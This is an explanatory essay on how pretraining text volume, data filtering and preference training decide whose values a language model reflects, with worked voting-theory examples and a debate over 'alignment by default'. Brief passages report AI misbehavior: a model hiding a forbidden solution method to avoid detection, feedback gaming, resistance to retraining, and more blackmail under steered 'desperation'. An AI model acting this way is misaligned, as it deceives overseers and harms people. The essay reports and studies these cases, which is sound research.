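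The next step is to divide the places where c occurs according to who wrote them:

q(a|c) = Σ_g P(g|c) p(a|c,g)

P(g|c) is group g's share of the text in which c occurs, and p(a|c,g) is the share of that group's text containing c that continues with a. *SoK* (2023), a survey of what language models memorize, uses a formula of the same form to describe a model as a weighted mixture of the writing styles of authors or demographic groups.

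This formula, called text-volume weighting, doesn't include the number of people in each group. People who never write about a subject have no weight on it, however many of them there are. A newspaper column that 200 sites reprint counts 200 times unless developers remove the copies. A group's weight also changes with the context. Ethiopians, for example, could write most of the text about one of their holidays but almost none about gun laws.

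### A worked example

Suppose a country has two groups that disagree about a new law. (The figures are invented.)

| | Share of people | Share of relevant text | Approve of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Group B | 90% | 40% | 30% |

Suppose 10% of people write 60% of the text about a law, and 80% of them approve of it, compared with 30% of everyone else. A poll weights the two groups by their number of people and finds 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35% approval. A base model that has learned the text perfectly weights them by how much they write, so it answers "approve" 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it answers "approve" every time, even though about two thirds of the public oppose the law.

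An average member of Group A has 13.5 times the weight of an average member of Group B (60/10 divided by 40/90). "Approve" becomes the most likely answer once Group A writes more than 40% of the text, even if it writes less than half.

Unequal writing skews the text only when people who write a lot hold different views from people who write little. The gap between approval in the text and approval among the public equals the covariance between how much people write and whether they approve, divided by the average amount written. The example assumes that the people who write in each group think like those who don't. If Group B's few writers were unusually keen on the law, the model would overstate approval even more.

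The same formula explains how a prompt can steer a base model, even with words unrelated to the law. Suppose the words "my grandchildren" appear in 1% of Group B's texts about the law and 0.1% of Group A's. After a prompt containing those words, Group A's share of the matching text falls from 60% to 13%. If grandparents share their group's views, the model's approval falls from 60% to about 37%, because most texts that match the prompt come from Group B.

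### Sampling as a lottery, the likeliest answer as a plurality vote

Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. It can describe what a model does when the people who wrote its training text disagree.

Sampling from a model at a temperature of 1 is like drawing one relevant text at random and repeating its author's opinion. If each person had written one such text, this would be fair in several respects. An opinion held by 30% of people would be repeated 30% of the time, and nobody would gain by lying about their opinion, since it would matter only when their own text was drawn.

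Weighting people by how much they write violates a basic fairness condition that voting theorists call anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same when two people swap opinions. If a typical supporter in Group A swapped opinions with a typical opponent in Group B, the poll would still show 35%, but the model's approval would fall. The rule also rewards people for writing more. A campaign can gain by posting the same text ten thousand times, although it can't gain by misstating its view in a given text.

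Always choosing the most likely answer resembles plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. It still gives more weight to people who write more, and less common answers never appear. As in plurality voting, a majority can also lose when it is split between options that mean nearly the same thing. If 35% of texts call a law "good", 25% call it "right" and 40% call it "wrong", the most likely word is "wrong", even though 60% of the texts favor the law. Sampling avoids this because it produces one of the two favorable words 60% of the time.

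### Preference training as a Borda count

Preference training uses a different voting rule. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers usually fit a reward model that scores each answer so that higher-scoring answers tend to win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree, this standard method ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

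Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a reward model with the lowest possible loss ranks answers by Borda count. At that loss, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so an answer with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

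A Borda count favors answers that many people find acceptable, and it can overrule a majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults that preference training inherits, along with the fact that adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 55% of annotators want an assistant to recommend banning a product and 45% want it to recommend regulation. The ban wins a Borda count between the two. If someone then adds a clumsily worded copy of the "regulate" answer, which everyone ranks just below the original, the original "regulate" answer wins, even though 55% still prefer the ban.

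| Borda count | Two answers | With the copy | With the copy, if "ban" supporters misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Regulate | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Copy of "regulate" | – | 0.225 | 0.50 |

"Regulate" now wins because it beats "ban" 45% of the time and its own copy 100% of the time, although a majority still prefers "ban" to everything else. That majority can make "ban" win by claiming to prefer the clumsy copy to the original. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have such an incentive to misreport their preferences. Copies are common because annotators usually compare answers from a language model, which may produce many versions of the same answer.

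Some developers avoid part of this problem by accident, because they reduce the annotators' judgments on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win. In the example, "Ban" would win both of its votes. But this method counts a 55% majority as much as a unanimous one.

None of these rules measures how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Preference training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and hurts the poorer ones a lot. Text-volume weighting partly reflects how much people care about a subject, since those who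 care more tend to write more, but it also gives more weight to people who are paid to write.

Preference training can also give people unequal weight, because an annotator who makes 1,000 comparisons normally has ten times the influence of one who makes 100. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) corrects this by dividing each annotator's contribution by the number of comparisons that person made, a rule called "one person, one voice". It also weights annotators so that, as a group, they better represent the public. Developers can do this because they know which annotator made each comparison, whereas they rarely know how many web pages a given person wrote.

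Even a perfectly representative group of annotators wouldn't remove the weighting from pretraining, because the reward in the earlier tuning formula only multiplies the base model's probabilities. Suppose annotators who match the public, with 35% in favor, compare "approve" and "disapprove" in the worked example. With β = 1, the tuned model approves 45% of the time, between the poll's 35% and the text's 60%. With β = 10, which penalizes moving away from the base model less, it approves only 0.3% of the time.

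### Where real models depart from the rule

According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a model's predictions should approach the true frequencies if it has enough data, an architecture that can represent those frequencies, and effective optimization. Saunshi and colleagues point out that real models can't be expected to meet such conditions fully. The formula is therefore a starting point, and the size and direction of its errors have to be measured experimentally.

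*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested something close to the formula by training small models on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, the models gave the correct ones 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability, close to the 50% that frequency alone predicts. The small shortfall came from differences in length. When 80% of the solutions in the corpus followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

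The models gave random errors less probability than their share of the training data. The largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave correct solutions 59% of the probability when the errors were random. If opinions behave the same way, a group with a consistent outlook would keep its share of the model's answers, while people with unusual combinations of views would lose some of theirs. This is only a guess, because opinions, unlike mathematics problems, often have no correct answer.

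Writing style can also affect how much a person's text counts. For *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave a pretrained Llama 2 model conflicting biographies of them in different styles, with equal numbers of each. The model then assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the social media version in 60.7% of tests, and to the well-spelled version than to the poorly spelled one in 59.5%. The bias toward newspaper style was stronger in larger models. A journalist's claims may therefore count for more than the same number of claims in forum posts. The experiment tested facts such as birthplaces and employers, though, and a model may learn opinions differently.

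A small group's text may also have less effect than its share suggests because a model has limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% of the mix or less, and its recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it recalled almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

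Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model reduces its loss most by using its limited capacity on whatever gives the largest improvement per unit of capacity, and when biographies make up too small a share of the training data, other material gives more. Larger models learn biographies at smaller shares. Biographies are an extreme case because each contains several arbitrary facts. Learning that a group mostly opposes a law takes much less capacity than learning 320,000 people's birth dates, so limited capacity is more likely to keep a model from learning a small group's customs than the group's best-known opinions.

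The training process can further disadvantage minorities. Each step moves a model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss, which is computed from the gradient. If nearly all the examples come from a majority, they largely determine that direction. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved that under strong imbalance, a model that fits everyone lies very close to a "stereotypical" one that fits only the majority. Training can reach the stereotypical model first and then leave it slowly, because the remaining gradients are tiny.

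Bachoc and colleagues showed this with image and census data. When they removed 99% of the pictures in one of ten categories, the network's accuracy on that category stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data. In the census data, high-income women made up 3% of the examples, and the model took more than five times as long to reach 90% accuracy on them as to reach 90% overall. Larger image models had shorter delays, but didn't eliminate them.

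These networks weren't language models, and they went through the same examples many times, while a language model sees much of its text only once or a few times. A language model might have less opportunity to catch up, or its much larger size might make the delay unimportant. The experiments show that a low average loss can hide poor learning about a minority, but they don't show how much this affects opinions in a large language model.

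Survey questions cause a different problem because the result Saunshi and colleagues describe covers only contexts that occur in the corpus, and people seldom state their opinions by writing "Answer: B" under a list of options. Text in that format comes mostly from exams and quizzes, where the letter depends on which option is correct. For a survey prompt that never occurs in the corpus, P(g|c) is undefined, and the model's answer depends on how it generalizes from other text. This may partly explain why early base models spread their answers so evenly over the options. A prompt written as an interview is closer to text in which people voice opinions, but the people journalists interview aren't typical of the public either.

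### Choosing the text means choosing the weights

Developers change how much weight documents get whenever they remove or repeat text. A document that appears k times in training has k times the weight of one that appears once, and a document that a filter removes has none. In the worked example, removing half of Group B's text and keeping all of Group A's would raise approval from 60% to 67.5%. Keeping all the text but including Group A's three times would raise it to 71%.

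Developers could also move the model towards the poll by giving Group B's text more weight. It would have to count 13.5 times as much as Group A's to bring approval back to 35%. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, recommends against repeating any part of the data more than about four to seven times, because further repeats add little. Repeating Group B's text seven times would bring approval down to 39%, most of the way to the poll. Dropping most of Group A's text would close the remaining gap, but the model would lose whatever else it could have learned from that text. Either method requires developers to know which group wrote each text.

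In practice, developers choose how much weight to give different kinds of text for reasons such as benchmark performance. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents. It removed 84.6% of them by filtering for spam, length, repetition and language, keeping only English. It then removed duplicates, which cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The team sorted these into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, trained many tiny models on different mixtures, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on benchmark tasks such as mathematics, coding and answering questions.

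| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic documents | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |

The last column divides the tokens in the mix by the tokens available. The high weights for code and mathematics probably have little direct effect on the model's opinions, because P(g|c) depends only on text in which the context occurs, and a topic like abortion rarely comes up in code. The choices among web pages matter more. A web topic's weight depends on how much it helps with the benchmarks, and the team repeated the highest-quality pages within each topic more often. An essay about a local religious dispute could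 lose weight for both reasons.

Developers can also decide how much copies count. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model with 70 billion parameters, whose developers first removed duplicates so that repetition would be "a design choice, not an accident". They then repeated web documents according to how many copies they had found, using that number as a rough sign of quality. A document with two to five copies counted three times, and one with more than 1,000 copies counted ten times. This greatly reduces the advantage of mass copying, but a widely reprinted article still has several times the weight of a diary entry that nobody copied.

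Some methods set a page's weight without using its content. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) selects training text by how central a website is in the network of links between sites. Central sites tend to be large platforms dominated by English, while small organizations, niche communities and sites in other languages are more often at the edges. The study didn't measure how its selection affects different groups' shares of the text, but favoring central sites would probably give more weight to people whose writing already has a lot of weight.

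## Whether skewed values can be called "human values"

Several writers on AI safety see training on human text as a reason for optimism because they think it makes an advanced AI less likely to develop goals that no person would share. They focus far more on whether the AI's values are human than on which humans those values come from.

### The argument from human text

The optimistic argument has four steps:

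1. Human writing is full of human values.
2. A model has to learn those values to predict the writing well.
3. Tuning mostly selects from what the model learned in pretraining.
4. An advanced AI built this way therefore starts near human values, and developers only have to correct it modestly.

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) estimates a chance of about 70% that neural networks trained only to predict represent human values in a simple way. Wentworth points out that a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain everything there is to know about their values, but nobody could point to the part that represents them. Neural networks may be different, because those trained only to predict often represent trees with one neuron or a simple pattern of activity, without being explicitly taught the concept. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction,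 a concept that summarizes whatever information about a thing matters at a distance.

That representation would also have to guide what the AI does. Feedback from people only approximates what they want, so an AI could learn to satisfy the people giving feedback instead. Wentworth hopes for feedback that is good enough to lead the AI to its existing concept of human values, but too noisy for the AI to learn how the feedback was produced. Wentworth puts the chance of this at 10% to 20% if the simple representation exists. Multiplying that by the chance that it exists gives 7% to 14%, and Wentworth's overall estimate is about 10%, or half that in the long term.

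Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose were far more confident in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, as Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). They argue that values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them and children learn them within a few years. They conclude that an AI should learn them before it becomes capable of catastrophic harm.

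Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) updates the argument for language models. It argues that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas such as help and harm relate to each other. To predict what people write next, a model has to learn, for example, that a promise binds the speaker and that an accusation calls for a response. One Reddit post calling taxes dumb teaches it very little, but millions of similar judgments teach it what people tend to praise and resent. Tuning then makes some of these patterns more prominent.

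As evidence, Cosmos Institute cites a March 2026 study of thousands of human decisions in strategic games. When people played several rounds and could reward each other or retaliate, base models predicted their choices better than tuned versions by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. In single-round games, the tuned models did better. This supports the claim that pretraining teaches models how people behave, but that behavior includes retaliation.

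Some writers think events have already settled the matter. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey their meaning and preferences to a computer, which they couldn't do ten years ago. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the blogger agarriga describes current AIs as nice and somewhat naive, and says they are basically coming to do what their users intend.

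### Understanding values and caring about them

The best-known objection is that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Soares calls the understanding obvious and the caring "the hard bit". An AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann might use his habits of thought to notice that it isn't human, examine its own motives and find that they differ from those of the people directing it.

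Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the essay. The essay claimed that human values are easy for a model to use in decisions, as well as to recognize. If so, a model that gradually becomes more capable would be aligned before it was dangerous.

Surveys can't settle this dispute, because they mostly test what models know or express. Cosmos Institute concedes part of the objection, noting that being able to play a saint and a villain equally well doesn't make an actor a saint. But both sides usually write about "human values" as if there were only one set to understand or care about.

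### The values of some humans

People who write more have more influence on a base model, so its values may all come from humans but mostly from a few groups of them.

A network could have a simple representation of what a particular person values without having one of what humanity values. Wentworth expects humans to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. But oaks and pines branch differently, so a model that understands trees has learned how branching varies rather than one pattern that all trees share. Pope and Belrose's point about children has the same limit, because children in Sweden and Jordan both learn their society's values within a few years but learn different things about religion and divorce.

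Cosmos Institute accepts that the normative prior depends on the makeup of the training text, but replies that alignment would still partly come from pretraining rather than all being added afterwards. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whose values the model is aligned with. The essay's claim that models "inherit all of us" is also overstated, since people who never wrote anything public contribute very little.

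This objection becomes more serious the more pretraining matters. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that what the pretraining text says about AI affects how a model later behaves, and that tuning weakens this effect without removing it. It also cites research on "alignment elasticity", models' tendency to resist further training and revert to what they learned in pretraining. If good dispositions persist this way, a cultural skew could too. Earlier experiments showed that tuning can quickly change a model's stated opinions, but the change may not last.

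### Cultural differences and alien goals

Defenders of the argument can reply that the values of different human cultures are similar compared with the range of things an AI could want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that would turn everything it could reach into paperclips. Swedes and Jordanians disagree about divorce, but neither group would want that. Even misbehavior by models can seem human. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model sometimes reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. Cosmos Institute compares such behavior to the shortcuts people take under pressure.

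This reply offers some reassurance about the strangest goals. However, nobody knows how to measure distance across all possible goals, so the claim that cultural differences are small rests on extreme examples such as the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that would turn the solar system into paperclips. Even differences that look small by this comparison matter to people, who have fought wars over religious disagreements.

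The differences also matter more when the AI has more power. A chatbot that gives slightly Western advice about weddings is a minor problem, but the same skew could be serious in a system that decided asylum cases. Carlsmith, in a series of essays on "otherness and control", describes a tendency in thinking about AI risk to count more and more agents as misaligned, including other humans. Many people wouldn't trust a neighbor to reshape the universe according to the neighbor's values, and they would have no more reason to trust an AI that had learned those values perfectly.

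Even widely shared human values may not be safe for an AI to adopt. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

### Directing a model to other values

The default might matter less if a model that knows many value systems can adopt whichever one a user wants. A Kenyan user who finds the model's advice too American could say so, and the model would adjust if agarriga is right about how well models follow intentions.

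A model's default values aren't permanent, but steering works least well for some of the groups that models neglect most, including people in Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) also warns that a model can respond to a demographic label by relying on stereotypes instead of people's actual preferences.

Someone also has to steer the model. Many users won't know that another cultural setting would give them different advice, so they will often get the developer's default. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that this flexibility also lets people remove or reverse the tuning that makes a model safe.

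Following a user's intentions can also cause harm. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives the example of a model that faithfully helps a political party win votes. Under competitive pressure, the model might develop campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate, which most people would oppose.

This reply is also in tension with the argument it is meant to defend, because the easier it is to direct a model to any value system, the less sense it makes to claim that pretraining has already placed it near a particular one.

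### Looking for a shared moral core

People everywhere may share some basic moral values that a model would learn from almost any large body of text. Human rights documents offer some support for this. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compares the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with regional charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. All four documents include commitments to dignity, equality and the protection of basic rights, although the African charter gives more weight to collective rights and the other two regional charters stress state sovereignty and local values.

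But governments wrote these charters, and their citizens don't always agree with them. When the World Values Survey asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, 91% of New Zealanders chose "never", compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. Most Tajik respondents chose a point between "never" and "always" on the ten-point scale, so some of them may have disapproved almost as strongly as the New Zealanders, but the gap is still very large for a question about violence.

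Surveys also tend to make the shared core look smaller than it is. Pollsters have little reason to ask whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and several studies of language models deliberately picked questions on which countries or groups disagree. These data are therefore good for finding disagreement but not for measuring how much people agree on overall.

Ziems and colleagues observe that ideals such as privacy, safety and justice recur in work on technology, but people disagree about how to put them into practice. The same is probably true of the moral core more generally. Most people value both honesty and respect for their elders, but a parent can hold both values and still not know what to do when the grandparents condemn a gay grandson. People often ask chatbots for advice on this kind of conflict.

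Agreement today also doesn't mean that people will agree more in the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that neither current moral agreement nor past moral progress is a good reason to expect people to converge on wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be.

### Less Western answers and human rights

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether making a model less Western could have a moral downside. They gave the World Values Survey to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. For each model, they ranked 66 countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's, then compared that ranking with the countries' rankings on each of the five WEIRD traits.

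Their measure, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.42 means that 71% of country pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

The researchers had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judge whether each answer violated any article of the four human rights documents. They counted an answer as a violation if at least two of the three models judged it to be one.

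| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with being Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Correlation with being democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Violations, Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Violations, Southeast Asian charter | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Violations, Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
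| Violations, African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

All five models matched democratic countries better than undemocratic ones. How closely they matched a country correlated only 0.15 to 0.18 with its national income, which conflicts with earlier studies that found wealth to be one of the best predictors. By the same measure, the models were less skewed toward WEIRD countries on all five traits than the participant samples in studies presented at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction.

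GPT-3.5's answers show where the match with WEIRD countries came from. It agreed that immigration strengthens cultural diversity, as did 71% of Dutch respondents but only 19% of Iraqis. It also expressed "quite a lot" of confidence in the police, an answer given by 60% of Germans and 31% of Libyans. Some of the matches have little to do with values. For example, GPT-3.5 answered that police and soldiers in the neighborhood don't interfere in people's private lives at all, which may be truer in Singapore than in Kenya.

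Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures are the percentage-point gaps between these models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. Compared with GPT-3.5, which the researchers call the most WEIRD model, BLOOM had only 1.7 points more violations, or about five answers on a survey of about 280 questions, and Qwen had 0.1 points more. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 clearly did best, but the results don't show violations rising steadily as models become less Western.

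The judging adds more uncertainty. The researchers checked 150 answers by hand and found the judges right 91% of the time. But since only about 14% of answers counted as violations, a judge that never found any would be right about 86% of the time. One answer counted as a violation came from GPT-4 and BLOOM, which said that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, but that answer describes a violation of political rights without approving of it.

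Other examples are more troubling. Llama 3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. It makes more sense to ask whether a model that advises millions of people should express such opinions as its own than to call them violations of human rights, since the Universal Declaration protects the right to hold opinions.

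BLOOM is also an older and weaker model. If it answered some questions almost at random, it would look less Western and would also agree with more discriminatory statements, without having learned those views from any culture.

The survey respondents' answers are better evidence of a conflict than the models' answers. In all seven of the researchers' examples, people in less WEIRD countries were more likely to give the answer that the judges counted as a violation. A model that reproduced Zimbabweans' answers would therefore agree more often that men should be the ones to provide for the family. Developers can't always make a model both more representative of a population and more consistent with human rights. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on explicit human rights principles, but expect this to only partly resolve the tension.

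### Three meanings of pluralism

Whether a model should match a population depends on the model's purpose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguished three ways for a model to handle disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

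| Kind of pluralism | What the model should do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Give the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Compare its answers with residents' |
| Overton | Present all three positions | Check that it covers the views people hold and can defend |
| Steerable | Follow a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | Check that it represents that priority faithfully |

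Matching the population gives every resident's view the same weight, which is what a researcher needs to simulate a survey. It is less suitable for a chatbot, because a resident who asks for advice would get one answer drawn at random and might never learn that the others exist.

Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable, avoids this by giving each reader the whole range. Developers also don't have to estimate how many people hold each view. But someone has to decide which views belong in the range. If a model included every view that many people hold, an answer about domestic violence in Tajikistan would include the view that beating one's wife is sometimes justified. Developers who leave that view out are applying a moral standard rather than just describing opinion. Overton pluralism also doesn't suit tasks that require a single choice, such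 as booking a flight.

Adapting a model to each user respects people whose views are unusual in their country, such as a secular Jordanian whom a national average would misrepresent. But anyone who doesn't state their values still gets the model's default. Adapting also doesn't help when people with different values have to live with the same decision, such as a hospital's rule about who gets treated first.

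The studies in Wu and Bodhwani's review addressed 38 combinations of aim and population. Of these, 16 concerned steering (steerable pluralism), 18 concerned matching (distributional pluralism) and only 4 concerned covering a range of views (Overton pluralism). None of those four checked whether a model covered the views within a particular country or subgroup.

### Which weights would be fair

Matching a population still requires deciding how to count people. Wu and Bodhwani write the opinion of a whole population as an average of its groups' opinions, weighted by each group's share of the population. Text-volume weighting uses the same formula, but with each group's share of the text as the weight.

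Counting people equally seems the natural correction, but international comparisons often count countries equally instead. Suppose that 30% of people in a country of 90 million approve of a policy, while 80% approve in each of two countries of 5 million. Counting people equally gives an approval rate of 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35%. Counting countries equally gives (30% + 80% + 80%) / 3, or about 63%. Developers could also count only the people who use the model, or weight people by how much an issue affects them, which would give pregnant women more say about abortion.

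How to weight different people's values is a moral choice, and developers can't settle it with survey data. Counting people equally doesn't favor anyone for being rich or talkative, though a majority can still outvote the people most affected. Weighting values by text volume is the hardest to defend as fair, because it depends on who had an internet connection, time to write and a website that a crawler happened to visit.

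A model can also match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages would still match the overall 50%, but its total variation distance from each group would be 0.6.

### Wiser values instead of average ones

Klingefjord and colleagues propose building a model's values from people's judgments about which values are wiser. They argue that earlier attempts to collect public values produced a mix of policies, goals and vague hopes. For example, one attempt produced "The AI should be fun" as a shared value.

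One definition, borrowed from the philosopher Charles Taylor, treats values as criteria that people use in making choices and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately is a value, but needing one that is open is only a practical requirement.

In their method, a chatbot interviews participants about a difficult request and summarizes what matters to each of them on a short "values card". Participants then compare pairs of cards and choose the value they think is wiser in that situation. Their choices form a "moral graph" that links each value to the ones people consider wiser. The researchers also set out six criteria for judging such a method, including whether people accept the result as legitimate and whether a powerful outsider could manipulate it.

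One request that participants considered came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The values they gave included encouraging her to make her own choice and helping her find people with more life experience to talk to. A single reply could do both, even though people who argue about abortion in terms of "freedom" and "tradition" may seem to have nothing in common. An average of "for" and "against" wouldn't tell the model what to write.

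The researchers tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, even though the method didn't define experts in advance.

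These results suggest that people can accept a process that doesn't simply count their opinions. But the method still depends on whom the researchers ask. Americans may agree about which values are wiser partly because they share a culture, and the trial can't show whether Swedes and Jordanians would agree too. The interviewer is itself a language model, so its biases could affect how it words people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on the graph for later work.

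### Humanlike values and values people would endorse

The claim that pretraining gives a model "human values" can mean that those values are humanlike, drawn from people's concepts, concerns and habits, or that humanity would endorse them as its own.

Decent evidence supports the first claim, although models' answers vary far less than people's. Cosmos Institute also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has patterns of activity that correspond to emotions and seem to come largely from pretraining. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model used blackmail more often in a test. Values can therefore be humanlike without being good. Skew in the training text doesn't undermine this claim either, since Finnish values are as human as Ethiopian ones.

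The claim about endorsement is much harder to support. Most people had no say in which text developers used or how heavily they weighted it. But people might not approve of a perfectly representative model either. Many would object to a chatbot that defended wife-beating as often as the world's population does, and some people outside the West may prefer a model's liberal defaults to the majority opinion in their own country. To find out, researchers would have to ask people, and the closest attempt here asked only 500 Americans.

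People can also come to reject values they once held. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth argues that "human values" and "goodness" don't mean the same thing in ordinary use. Dale and Saad go further and discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that undermines them. Talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, shows what it might mean to fix an AI's values at one point in history. The values it expresses came from real people, but many of their descendants wouldn't choose them today.

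For this reason, Forethought makes a case for AIs that revise their values in response to careful philosophical argument, rather than AIs that lock in current human values. Such an AI would still need a standard for what counts as an improvement, and it would probably learn its first standard from the same training text.
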